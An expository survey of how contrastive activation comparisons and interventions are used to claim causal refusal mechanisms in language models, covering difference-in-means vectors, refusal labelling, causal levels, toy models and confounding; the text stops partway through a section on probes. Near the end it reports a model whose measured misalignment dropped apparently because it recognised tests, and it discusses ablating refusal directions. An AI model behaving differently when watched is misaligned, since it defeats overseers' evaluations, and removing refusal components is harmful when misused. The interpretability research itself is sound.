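# Contrastive activation comparisons as evidence for causal safety mechanisms in language models

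## How refused and complied prompts are compared inside a model

In a contrastive activation comparison, a researcher runs a language model on two sets of prompts, records some of the numbers it computes along the way, and looks for places where the two sets differ. Much of this work concerns refusal. Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and researchers want to know which part of a model produces the refusals. A comparison may find a part that has high values before refusals and low values before answers. Calling that part the safety mechanism is a further, causal claim that the model refuses because of this part and would refuse less without it.

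Many other comparisons follow the method of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they ran chat models on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones (describing two benefits of going to college, for instance). For each prompt, they recorded one activation vector, at one layer and one token. They then subtracted the average vector for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones. The resulting vector is called a refusal direction if removing or adding it changes how often the model refuses, as it did in the 13 models they studied.

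### Where the activations come from

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. That vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3 8B, a model from Meta). No layer replaces the vector. Each one adds something to it, and the running total at a token position is the residual stream. A layer makes two additions. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and its MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time, then processes the result. Writing $h_i^{(l)}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$, and leaving out some details of normalization:

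$$\tilde{h}_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{h}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{h}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the vector at a given layer and token position for a given prompt. A component is any part of the model that someone makes a causal claim about, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a direction in the residual stream.

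The choice of token position matters. Before a request reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn starts and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. The same few template tokens therefore follow every instruction. Arditi and colleagues took their activations from these tokens, at which point the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its reply. Because the tokens never vary, any difference between two prompts at these positions must have come from the earlier text, through attention. In Llama-3 8B, they chose layer 12 and the fifth token from the end.

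### The difference in means

Fix a layer and a token position, and let $h(x)$ be the activation there for prompt $x$. For two sets of prompts $A$ and $B$, containing $|A|$ and $|B|$ prompts, the difference in means is

$$d = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose a model refuses two prompts, with activations (5, 3) and (3, 3), and answers two others, with activations (0, 1) and (2, 1). The refused prompts average (4, 3) and the answered ones (1, 1), so the difference is $d$ = (3, 2). This vector points from the answered average to the refused average, and its length is the distance between them. Researchers usually compare two such vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

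The formula works for any two sets of prompts, whatever rule a researcher used to sort them.

### Two contrasts and four groups

An outcome contrast compares prompts the model refused with prompts it complied with. An input contrast compares prompts labelled harmful with prompts labelled harmless, regardless of how the model responded. The 2024 experiment used an input contrast, with its two sets drawn from collections of harmful and harmless instructions.

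Later papers often confuse the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts with the contrast between refused and complied prompts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as following the original work, but its formula averages over refused and non-refused prompts. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) also credits Arditi and colleagues with a contrast between refused and complied requests, then calls the same contrast "harmful-versus-harmless" in an appendix. The confusion is understandable because the models in the 2024 experiment refused nearly every harmful request and hardly any harmless ones, so both contrasts would compare almost the same prompts.

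Crossing the label with the outcome gives four groups:

| | Model refused | Model complied |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt labelled harmful** | harmful-refused | harmful-complied |
| **Prompt labelled harmless** | harmless-refused | harmless-complied |

An outcome contrast subtracts the average activation for complied prompts from the average for refused prompts, while an input contrast subtracts the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. If the model refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless one, the refused prompts are exactly the harmful ones, so the two contrasts are identical. If it complies with even one harmful prompt or refuses even one harmless one, the contrasts average over different sets of prompts, and the resulting vectors would be equal only by coincidence.

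In the small example, if the two refused prompts are harmful and the two answered prompts are harmless, the outcome contrast and the input contrast are both (3, 2). Adding two prompts makes them diverge. One is a harmful prompt that the model answers, with activation (4, 1), and the other is a harmless prompt that it refuses, with activation (1, 3). The refused prompts now average (3, 3) and the answered ones (2, 1), so the outcome contrast is (1, 2). The harmful prompts average (4, 2.33) and the harmless ones (1, 1.67), so the input contrast is (3, 0.67). The cosine similarity between the two contrasts is about 0.63, an angle of roughly 50 degrees.

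In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether they were refused, then computed the difference in mean activations for several pairs of groups. Their reference vector was the harmful-refused mean minus the harmless-complied mean, over nearly 20,000 prompts. Samples of only 32 prompts from each of those two groups reproduced it closely, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.96. Subtracting the harmless-complied mean from the harmless-refused mean instead gave vectors with a mean cosine similarity of only 0.10 to the reference. Some of that gap may come from the data, since harmless-refused prompts are scarce and vectors built on them from different datasets agreed poorly with each other (about 0.15). Still, "refused minus complied" could describe either kind of vector, depending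 on which groups the prompts came from.

The number of harmful and harmless prompts that a model refuses or answers depends on the model and the prompts. Epifantsev and colleagues put 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to Llama-3.1-8B ten times each, and it refused in about 10% of the responses. Qwen3-8B refused in 1.3%. If researchers label all of these questions harmful and average their activations, most of the average comes from questions the model answered. Researchers can also remove prompts whose label doesn't match the model's expected response. Arditi and colleagues dropped from their validation and test sets the harmful prompts that the model seemed likely to answer and the harmless prompts that it seemed likely to refuse.

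A model may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next, because models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. The Llama model refused some questions on only a few of its ten runs, so Epifantsev and colleagues sorted its questions into never refused, refused on one to five runs, and refused on six or more. The activation on the last token of the prompt is the same on all ten runs, because the model computes it before picking any word of the reply. The same activation can therefore precede both outcomes, and calling a prompt "refused" depends on a rule about how often the model refuses it. Arditi and colleagues avoided the problem by always taking the most probable token, which gives each prompt a single outcome but doesn't show how close the prompt came to the other one.

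### Deciding what counts as a refusal

An outcome contrast also requires a way to decide which responses are refusals. The simplest is to search for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". They also showed that this method can misclassify responses. A response can open with a stock phrase and then supply the harmful content. A response can also avoid the phrases without giving the user what they wanted. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one model explained that it is round, and the phrase search counted this as a non-refusal.

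Phrase lists do much worse outside the setting they were built for. Glass and Miron (2026), in *CompOrca*, labelled all 4.2 million examples of a public instruction-tuning dataset and tested a widely reused list on them. Only 12.6% of the responses the list flagged were noncompliant by their labels, and the list found only 6.3% of all noncompliant responses. Ordinary answers often contain "I cannot". The test was harsh because their noncompliant category also includes responses such as "the passage does not contain the answer", which are not safety refusals.

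A second option is to have another model label the response. On test prompts designed to be confusable, Joad and colleagues found that WildGuard, an open classifier, matched the human label on 96.3% of the responses where three annotators agreed, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. WildGuard's figure fell to 89.5% when they included responses that had divided the annotators, such as a clarifying question or a disclaimer followed by partial help. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that a general-purpose language model acting as judge agreed with the settled human label on 95 of 100 responses.

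These figures do not apply to every dataset. For *The Alignment Veto* (2025), human annotators reread 500 responses that a phrase search combined with a small judge model had marked as refusals, and found a substantive answer in 27.2% of them. Judges are also inconsistent. Glass and Miron ran the same judge over their data five times, and more than half of the responses it flagged on any one pass went unflagged on at least one other. "Complied" often means only "did not refuse". WildGuard judges separately whether a response refuses and whether it is harmful, and *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) warns against treating the absence of a refusal as compliance.

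The third option skips the response altogether. Models tend to open their refusals with the same few tokens, so Arditi and colleagues added up the probabilities that the model gives to those tokens as the first word of its reply:

$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of refusal tokens and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$. This is fast and gives a degree of refusal instead of a yes or no. Epifantsev and colleagues checked how well such tokens single out refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, the token "I" opened 99.5% of refused responses and 1.7% of the others. In Qwen3-8B, "I" or "As" opened 94.4% of refused responses and 0.8% of the others. Qwen3-8B refused so rarely, however, that this 0.8% amounts to some 230 responses, compared with about 350 refusals that open the same way. The check is also partly circular, because refusals were identified by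 searching for phrases like "I cannot".

Labelling errors distort the difference in means. Suppose that a share $a$ of the prompts in the refused set were actually answered, and a share $b$ of those in the complied set were actually refused. If the mislabelled prompts are typical of their true group, the measured difference is $(1 - a - b)$ times the true one. An error rate of 27% on one side would then shorten the vector by about a quarter without changing its direction. But the mislabelled prompts are probably not typical. They are the ones that drew hedged answers and clarifying questions, and such prompts can change the vector's direction as well as shorten it.

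### Observing a value and setting it

Even with perfect labels, a difference in means only describes which activations occur with which prompts. A causal claim involves more, which statisticians and computer scientists represent with causal graphs. Each node is a quantity that can vary. An arrow from one node to another means that changing the first, with everything else held fixed, can change the second. A missing arrow is also a claim, usually a stronger one, that no such effect exists.

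The basic graph for refusal has three nodes: the prompt P, the component's activation M, and the outcome R, which is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. When the component is a direction, M is a single number that measures how far the activation extends along that direction.

```
P (prompt) ──────> M (component) ───?──> R (refusal)
│                                        ^
└──────── the rest of the model ─────────┘
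```

The arrow from P to M is certain because the model computes M from the prompt. The lower path shows that the prompt can also affect refusal through the rest of the model. Calling M a safety mechanism means claiming that the arrow with the question mark exists.

Neither contrast measures the arrow from M to refusal. The input contrast is the average of M on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones, so it concerns the arrow from P to M and doesn't involve refusal. The outcome contrast does involve refusal, but it shows how M differs between refused and complied prompts, not whether changing M would change the outcome.

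The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced notation that distinguishes the two kinds of question. $P(R = 1 \mid M = m)$ is the probability of refusal among prompts that produce the value $m$ for M. $P(R = 1 \mid do(M = m))$ is the probability of refusal when someone sets M to $m$, whatever value the prompt would have produced. In the graph, setting M deletes the arrow from P to M and leaves every other arrow in place.

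The two can differ arbitrarily. Suppose that half the prompts are harmful, and that M is 1 on every harmful prompt and 0 on every harmless one. The model refuses 90% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones, entirely through the lower path, so M has no effect on R. The refusal rate is then 90% among prompts with M = 1 and 10% among prompts with M = 0. The average of M is 0.9 on refused prompts and 0.1 on complied ones, an outcome contrast of 0.8, which on a plot would look like evidence that M affects refusal. Yet the model refuses 50% of all prompts under both $do(M = 1)$ and $do(M = 0)$.

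On its own, a difference in means is compatible both with a causal graph that has an arrow from the component's activation M to refusal R and with one that lacks it. To support the claim that the component causes refusal, a researcher must add assumptions about the graph or interventions on the model. Unlike epidemiologists, people who study language models can carry out the $do$ operation, by overwriting an activation and letting the model continue running.

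## What it means to say that a component causes refusal

The statement that a component causes refusal can mean at least seven different claims, and a single experiment rarely supports all of them. Most people would say that a component causes refusal if a researcher overwrote its activation and the model stopped refusing.

In the table below, $R(x)$ is the outcome on prompt $x$ when the model runs without intervention, and $R_{M \leftarrow m}(x)$ is the outcome when a researcher sets the component's activation $M$ to $m$. The value $m_1$ is typical of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and $m_0$ is typical of harmless prompts that it answers.

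| Claim | Definition | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| M predicts refusal | $P(R = 1 \mid M = m)$ varies with $m$ | Recorded activations and outcomes, checked on new prompts |
| Setting M changes the refusal rate | $P(R = 1 \mid do(M = m))$ varies with $m$ | Runs in which the researcher sets M, over a stated set of prompts |
| On prompt $x$, the model would have answered had M differed | $R(x) = 1$ but $R_{M \leftarrow m_0}(x) = 0$ | A rerun of $x$ in which the researcher changes only M |
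| M is necessary for refusal | $R_{M \leftarrow m_0}(x) = 0$ for every prompt in a stated set that the model refuses | Reruns of those prompts with M removed |
| M is sufficient for refusal | $R_{M \leftarrow m_1}(x) = 1$ for every prompt in a stated set that the model answers | Reruns of those prompts with M switched on |
| M is the only such component | M meets one of these conditions and no other component of the same kind does | A search through the alternatives |
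| M represents harmfulness | M follows harmfulness when other properties of the prompt vary, and later layers use it that way | Prompts that separate harmfulness from what usually comes with it, plus interventions |

The word "every" makes necessity and sufficiency strict. In practice, researchers report a share, such as the share of refusals that disappear when they remove the component. The result also depends on which prompts they test. A head could be necessary for refusing requests about weapons but play no part in refusing requests for medical advice.

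### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorted causal questions into three ascending levels. Questions of association concern what tends to occur together. Questions of intervention concern what happens when someone sets a variable. Counterfactual questions concern how a past case would have turned out if something had been different. Evidence at one level does not answer a question at a higher level without further assumptions.

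*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example. At the level of association, a researcher checks whether a layer's activations on many prompts predict which prompts the model refused. If they do, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents refusal there, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

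In an intervention, the researcher sets the activation at a chosen layer and compares the resulting refusal rate with the usual one. If the rate changes, intervening at that layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

The counterfactual question is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it answered. A correct answer applies only to that run. Extending it to other prompts requires a structural model, which is a set of equations describing how each variable depends on the others.

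Removing a component can change the outcome on individual prompts without changing the overall refusal rate. Suppose that, across 100 prompts, removing M turns ten refusals into answers and ten answers into refusals. The refusal rate stays the same, although the outcome depended on M for twenty prompts.

Joshi and colleagues seem wrong to list the refusal-direction paper by Arditi and colleagues among works that describe purely associational evidence in causal terms. The difference in means is associational, but Arditi and colleagues also intervened by removing and adding that vector. It would be fairer to criticize their title for ambiguity. The claim that refusal is mediated by "a single direction" could mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, which interventions can support, or that only one such direction exists, which they did not test.

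### Is necessity a counterfactual claim?

Joshi and colleagues also hold the stricter view that the usual experiments cannot establish necessity at all. They argue that calling a component necessary means that, for a specific input, the output would have been different without it. That is a counterfactual claim, whereas ablation (replacing a component's contribution with zero, an average, or a value from another prompt) and activation patching (copying an activation from one run into another) give evidence about interventions.

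Joshi and colleagues base their argument on Pearl's three-step method for answering counterfactual questions. The first step, abduction, is to use everything known about the actual case to infer the background factors that produced it. The second, action, is to set the variable to its new value. The third, prediction, is to work out the result while holding the background factors fixed. They say that patching carries out the action step but lacks the structural model that the other two steps require.

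This is a serious obstacle in medicine, since nobody can go back and withhold a drug from a patient who has already taken it, but a language model can be rerun on the same prompt. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers have complete control over a network's computation and can read every value in it. If the model always takes the most probable token, the prompt and the weights determine the whole run, so there are no hidden background factors to infer. Rerunning the prompt with M set to $m_0$ then gives $R_{M \leftarrow m_0}(x)$ exactly. Average refusal rates can also provide information about individual prompts. If ablation lowers the refusal rate from 95% to 40%, then on at least 55% of the prompts the model refused with the component and answered without it.

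Random sampling makes it harder to tell whether a component caused a particular refusal. Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability 0.6, or 0.3 once M is set to $m_0$. It refused on one run, and we want to know whether it would have answered on that run had M been $m_0$. To simplify, let a single uniform random number $u$ between 0 and 1 decide the outcome. If the software refuses whenever $u$ is below the refusal probability, then $u$ was below 0.6 on this run. There is a 50% chance that $u$ was also below 0.3, in which case the model would have refused anyway.

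Now suppose the software puts the likelier outcome first. In the undisturbed model, refusal is likelier, so random numbers below 0.6 produce a refusal. With M at $m_0$, answering is likelier, so numbers below 0.7 produce an answer and the rest produce a refusal. Every run that ended in a refusal would therefore have ended in an answer if M had been at $m_0$. Both versions of the software refuse 60% of the time undisturbed and 30% of the time with M at $m_0$, so measuring refusal rates can't distinguish them. But anyone who saved a run's random number can replay the run with M at $m_0$ and see whether the refusal becomes an answer.

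The stricter view goes too far for claims about activations but has more force for claims about concepts. One such claim is that the model would have answered if it had not judged the request harmful. Nobody knows which activations make up "the same run without the judgement of harm", or what else should change with that judgement. A researcher could set a vector to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on a similar harmless prompt, and the three could give different outcomes. Choosing between them requires the structural model that Joshi and colleagues ask for. They leave open when patching amounts to a true counterfactual and recommend testing both necessity and sufficiency as a practical step.

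### Two heads that can refuse

Two toy models show that a component can be necessary for refusal without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. They follow an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), which describes components joined by an AND gate or an OR gate. Each toy model has two attention heads, A and B, which are both 1 on every harmful prompt and 0 on every harmless one. The either-head model refuses if A or B is 1, and the both-heads model refuses only if both are.

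If nobody intervenes, the two models behave identically. They refuse every harmful prompt and answer every harmless one, and the outcome contrast is 1 for each head in each model. Comparing activations, however carefully, cannot tell one model from the other. Interventions can:

| Experiment | Either-head model | Both-heads model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, remove A | Refuses | Complies |
| Harmful prompt, remove A and B | Complies | Complies |
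| Harmless prompt, switch on A | Refuses | Complies |
| Harmless prompt, switch on A and B | Refuses | Refuses |

In the either-head model, each head is sufficient for refusal but neither is necessary. Removing both heads ends all refusals, but a researcher who only removes them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. In the both-heads model, each head is necessary but neither is sufficient, so a researcher who only switches them on one at a time will reach the same wrong conclusion.

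Sufficiency also depends on what else is active. Suppose the both-heads model receives an ambiguous prompt that activates B but not A. The model answers, but switching on A makes it refuse, so A is sufficient for refusal when B is already active.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the direction of patching determines what it tests. Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether they are "sufficient to restore" it. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activations it replaces were "necessary to maintain" it. Neither result implies the other. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) agrees in its main text, but the caption to its illustration reverses the two directions, which suggests they are easy to confuse.

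*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends the analysis to circuits, sets of connected components that together carry out a task. It adds a third kind of gate, the ADDER, whose inputs each contribute part of the total. Patching recovers complete ADDER gates whether it breaks or restores the behaviour, but it recovers complete AND gates only when it breaks the behaviour and complete OR gates only when it restores it.

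### When an effect has more causes than it needs

The either-head model is a case of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes and each would have been enough alone. Mueller uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it. Under the philosopher David Lewis's definition, an event causally depends on another only if it would not have happened without the other. The shattering therefore depends on neither rock, though it would be odd to say that neither rock broke the bottle. Lewis did not think causation required such dependence.

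Mueller argues that the problem systematically affects any method that removes components one at a time. Some behaviours may have more redundant causes than others, and these methods would miss those causes more often. Refusal could plausibly be one of these behaviours if developers train a model to refuse in many different situations, though that is a guess.

It isn't clear how often real language models contain cases this pure. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. Researchers had found a related arrangement, in which a backup component takes over when another fails. Causes in neural networks usually add up, so each leaves some measurable trace. Suppose the probability of refusal is

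$$P(R = 1) = \sigma(-2 + 4A + 4B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model refuses 12% of the time with neither head active, 88% with one and 99.8% with both. Removing one head from a harmful prompt therefore leaves refusal very likely, and a researcher who records only the most probable outcome will see no change. The score inside the brackets, however, falls from 6 to 2, which is half of what the two heads contribute together. The same experiment can suggest that a head is irrelevant or that it does half the work, depending on the measure.

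Testing every combination of components would settle the matter, but there are too many to test. Llama-3 8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form more than half a million pairs and about 178 million groups of three. Mueller recommends a compromise that takes less computation: both removing components when they are active and switching them on when they are not. This would find both heads in the either-head model.

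Mueller also warns against assuming that the cause of a cause is a cause of the final effect. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in French only because an early component translates it. The refusal depends on the translation, and the translation depends on the request being in French. But the refusal doesn't depend on the request being in French, because the model refuses the English version too. So showing that A affects B and that B affects refusal doesn't show that A affects refusal.

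### The only component, and what it represents

To claim that a component is the only cause of refusal, a researcher has to rule out alternatives, and finding stronger effects from that component does not rule them out. In the either-head model, switching on A makes the model refuse every time, but so would switching on B. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* shows that this problem follows from a common goal of circuit research, which is to find the smallest circuit that fully reproduces a behaviour. Such a circuit keeps only one connection from each OR gate. A search for the smallest refusal circuit in the either-head model would therefore return A or B, whichever it reached first, and the result would pass every test of whether it reproduces the model's refusals.

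A claim of uniqueness also requires a criterion for what counts as a different component. Two vectors one degree apart would have nearly the same effect, so it makes little sense to count them as two mechanisms. An attention head and a direction that the head writes to may be two descriptions of one mechanism. Joshi and colleagues therefore define uniqueness relative to an equivalence class, a group of explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish.

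No single experiment covers all these possibilities. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), strong evidence for a circuit is a combination of results: patching the circuit restores the behaviour, ablating it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves the behaviour, and the effect carries over to new examples. Even then, several circuits might implement the same behaviour.

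The claim that a component represents harmfulness, or refusal, differs from the others because it is about meaning. Joshi and colleagues consider a vector that reliably makes a model refuse when a researcher adds it. This shows that the vector can control refusal, but the vector may mix several concepts or work by a route the model doesn't normally use. They would also want to see the vector work on different kinds of prompts, affect little besides refusal, and combine with other interventions as the proposed meaning predicts.

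Being able to read a concept from an activation is even weaker evidence of causation. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier research that found no correlation between how easily a property can be read from a model's activations and how much it matters to the model's task. The label given to a direction also depends on the examples used to find it. If the honest statements in a dataset are also the formal ones, a direction that separates them from the rest could represent honesty or formality, and there is no way to tell which from that data.

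### Two audits of the field

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often interpretability papers claim more than their methods support. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and placed the method and wording of each on Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual). For example, training a classifier on activations counted as association, while patching and ablation counted as intervention. They classed the word "predicts" as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. The wording was stronger than the method supported for 53.5% of the 185 claims they could score (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). Most of these were one level too strong, but 12.4% of all the claims were two levels too strong.

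The exact percentage deserves little weight. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main annotation under human oversight. When the same model classified the claims again with a fixed prompt, it found gaps in 41.9% of them. Across seven models that classified the full set, the figure ranged from 34% to 66%. All seven agreed on the level of the wording for only about a third of the claims. People set up checks against the original papers for 43 claims from 12 papers, and 16% of these claims needed corrections, mostly to their recorded locations.

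The gap rate also depends on the coding rules. Under these rules, any claim from an ablation study that a component was "necessary" automatically counted as a gap, so part of the result assumes the strict view of necessity. The rules also put "encodes" at the counterfactual level, while the checklist Joshi and colleagues offer authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. They acknowledge that many authors use the word loosely, and they say that nobody should cite the gap rate as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy.

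*Position* by Lin and Liu (2026), a separate paper despite the shared title, examines whether papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from an experiment. For patching, these include that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, that the patch does not activate a normally dormant one, and that the measured output reflects the behaviour of interest. None of the ten papers audited had a section setting out such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure of success, such as the size of a patching effect, as support for a causal claim without saying what would justify doing so, and three more did this in part.

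Lin and Liu sum up their position as "Validation is not identification." In the either-head model, for example, a large effect from switching on A validates the claim that A can produce refusals, but it doesn't show whether A is the pathway the model relies on.

The first audit covered ten deliberately chosen papers, and one person coded them, so its counts do not estimate how common the problem is. A second audit, by Joshi and colleagues, covered 30 papers with two coders and again found no section on identification assumptions. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, which would not normally show whether a paper has such a section. They also agreed poorly about whether papers disclosed their assumptions at all (a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The first audit is better evidence because it covered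 the main text. But none of its ten papers was about refusal, and Joshi and colleagues have not published their list of papers, so neither audit provides much evidence about refusal research in particular.

### Is it enough that a method works?

Some researchers think this concern with causal claims misses what matters. The best-known statement of that view is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and colleagues on its interpretability team published in December 2025. They had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks and proposed judging research by proxy tasks instead. These are measurable tasks that stand in for a goal nobody can yet test directly, such as making future models safe. A proxy task is good if success at it would persuade a researcher that they had moved closer to the goal.

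Nanda and colleagues' main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a vector associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single contrasting pair of prompts, and the researchers only partly understood what was happening inside the model, but Nanda and colleagues considered that enough.

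They do not reject causal claims. They say that understanding can itself be a proxy task if it leads to a prediction that could fail. For example, if a single direction mediates refusal, removing that direction should stop the model from refusing, and an experiment can test this.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would produce the same success but fail on the real goal. Suppose researchers test the either-head model on prompts that happen to activate only head A. Removing A ends every refusal, so they conclude that they have found the refusal mechanism. But the model still refuses prompts that activate head B, which the original result did not reveal.

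The two sides agree more than they first appear to. Google DeepMind warns that a proxy can diverge from the goal, as with a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying. It recommends testing on different kinds of data, which is one way to rule out alternative explanations. A footnote to the Sonnet 4.5 example also raises the possibility that the model would never have misbehaved on its own, and that misalignment-related concepts in the vector induced the behaviour. Nanda and colleagues doubt this happened but call it an important possibility to check.

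The vector may have created the misaligned behaviour rather than revealed it, which is a problem for the claim that success is enough. The rise to 8% would occur in either case, but the two cases would call for very different responses. The pragmatic test works well when people want the result itself, such as a model that refuses fewer harmless requests. It works less well when the result is a measurement, because the measurement's meaning depends on what the intervention did inside the model.

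Prediction alone is enough for some purposes. A company might flag harmful prompts for review by reading an activation while the model runs. This takes little extra computation because the model computes the activation anyway. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by János Kramár and colleagues on such monitors for Google's Gemini models as an example of claims that match their evidence. Kramár and colleagues describe how well the monitors perform, including where they fail to generalise, and do not claim that the monitors reveal a mechanism.

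Such a monitor can work even if the component has no effect on refusal. In the earlier example, where M only marked which prompts were harmful, a monitor that reads M would flag every harmful prompt, including the 10% that the model answers, which a company would most want to catch. The monitor depends only on the link between M and harmfulness, so the company would have to recheck that link whenever users start writing different kinds of prompts or developers retrain the model.

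## Confounding by what else differs between the prompts

The prompts that a model refuses usually differ from those it answers in topic, length, wording and sentence structure. The model's activations reflect all of these differences, so a comparison of the two sets also picks up those unrelated to refusal. Researchers often control for very few of them. For example, *ALTSTEER* (2026) derives its refusal vector from harmful prompts in a public safety dataset, split by whether the model refused or complied. The prompts were all harmful, but the two groups were not matched in any other way.

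### Confounders and mediators

A confounder is something that affects both the component's activation M and refusal R, so that the two are associated without one causing the other. In a causal graph, it has an arrow to each:

```
      C (phrasing, for example)
     / \
    v   v
    M   R
```

If commands raise M and also make the model more likely to refuse by some other route, M will tend to be higher before refusals even if it has no effect on them. Phrasing can affect refusal. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) found that models sometimes respond to a sentence's structure more than to its meaning, and that this can change whether they refuse. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that rewording a harmless task also changed how often models refused it.

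Phrasing can create a misleading association between M and refusal even when phrasing itself has no effect on refusal. If most of the harmful prompts come from a collection of commands and most of the harmless ones from a collection of questions, the choice of collection affects both phrasing, which affects M, and harmfulness, which affects refusal. The collection is the confounder, but comparing only prompts with the same phrasing would still remove that association.

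A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces part or all of its effect. If M makes the model refuse by activating a later component B, B is a mediator and the graph is M → B → R. Holding a confounder constant removes a bias, but holding a mediator constant removes some of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Researchers may not be able to tell a mediator from a confounder using recorded data. If B is the only link between M and refusal, M and refusal are unrelated among prompts with the same value of B, whether B causes M or M causes B.

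Until a language model starts writing its reply, activations in layer 20 cannot affect those in layer 12. An activation in layer 20 can therefore mediate the effect of one in layer 12 but cannot confound it. The phrasing of the prompt can confound that effect, because it can influence both activations.

### A component that responds only to commands

Consider a component whose activation M is 1 when a prompt is imperative ("Explain how...") and 0 otherwise, and suppose that nothing later in the model uses it. The model refuses 100 prompts, of which 90% are imperative, and answers another 100, of which 30% are imperative:

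| | Refused | Complied | Value of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imperative** | 90 | 30 | 1 |
| **Not imperative** | 10 | 70 | 0 |
| **Average of M** | 0.9 | 0.3 | |

The outcome contrast is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The model refuses 50% of the 200 prompts under both $do(M = 1)$ and $do(M = 0)$, so the causal effect of M is zero. Without intervention, the model refuses 75% of the prompts with M = 1 and 12.5% of those with M = 0, which looks like a large effect.

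We can match the prompts on phrasing by pairing each refused prompt with an answered one of the same type until no more pairs can be made. This gives 30 imperative pairs and 10 non-imperative pairs. M is the same for both prompts in every pair, so the difference falls from 0.6 to 0. The other 120 prompts have no partner, so we drop them.

M may still affect refusal even though the difference in M is zero after matching. If the example is altered so that M is the only reason the model refuses more commands than questions, every number in the table stays the same and matching still removes the difference. Matching shows that phrasing accounts for the whole difference in M, but not whether phrasing affects refusal through M or by another route. A researcher could test this by setting M to 0 on the commands. The model would still refuse 75% of them in the original example, but only 12.5% in the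 altered one.

A difference in means usually mixes several such influences. Suppose that imperative phrasing adds a vector $f$ to the activation, and harmful content adds a vector $g$. If imperative prompts are 60 percentage points more common in the refused set than in the complied set, and harmful prompts are 90 points more common, then

$$d = 0.6f + 0.9g.$$

The weights come from the researcher's prompts, not from anything the model does when it refuses, so different prompts would yield a different vector from the same model. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues encountered a similar mixture in Llama-3.1-8B. They compared harmful prompts, harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that sound harmful, and found that the sets differed along two dimensions. They interpreted these as harmfulness and topic, but had no independent way to check this interpretation. They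 also warn that methods relying on labelled contrasts favour concepts that people find easy to label.

### Probes that learned the phrasing

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined what probes learn when trained to tell malicious prompts from benign ones. They used seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and mainly took the last layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. The malicious prompts came from safety benchmarks such as HarmBench and the benign ones from general collections such as Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

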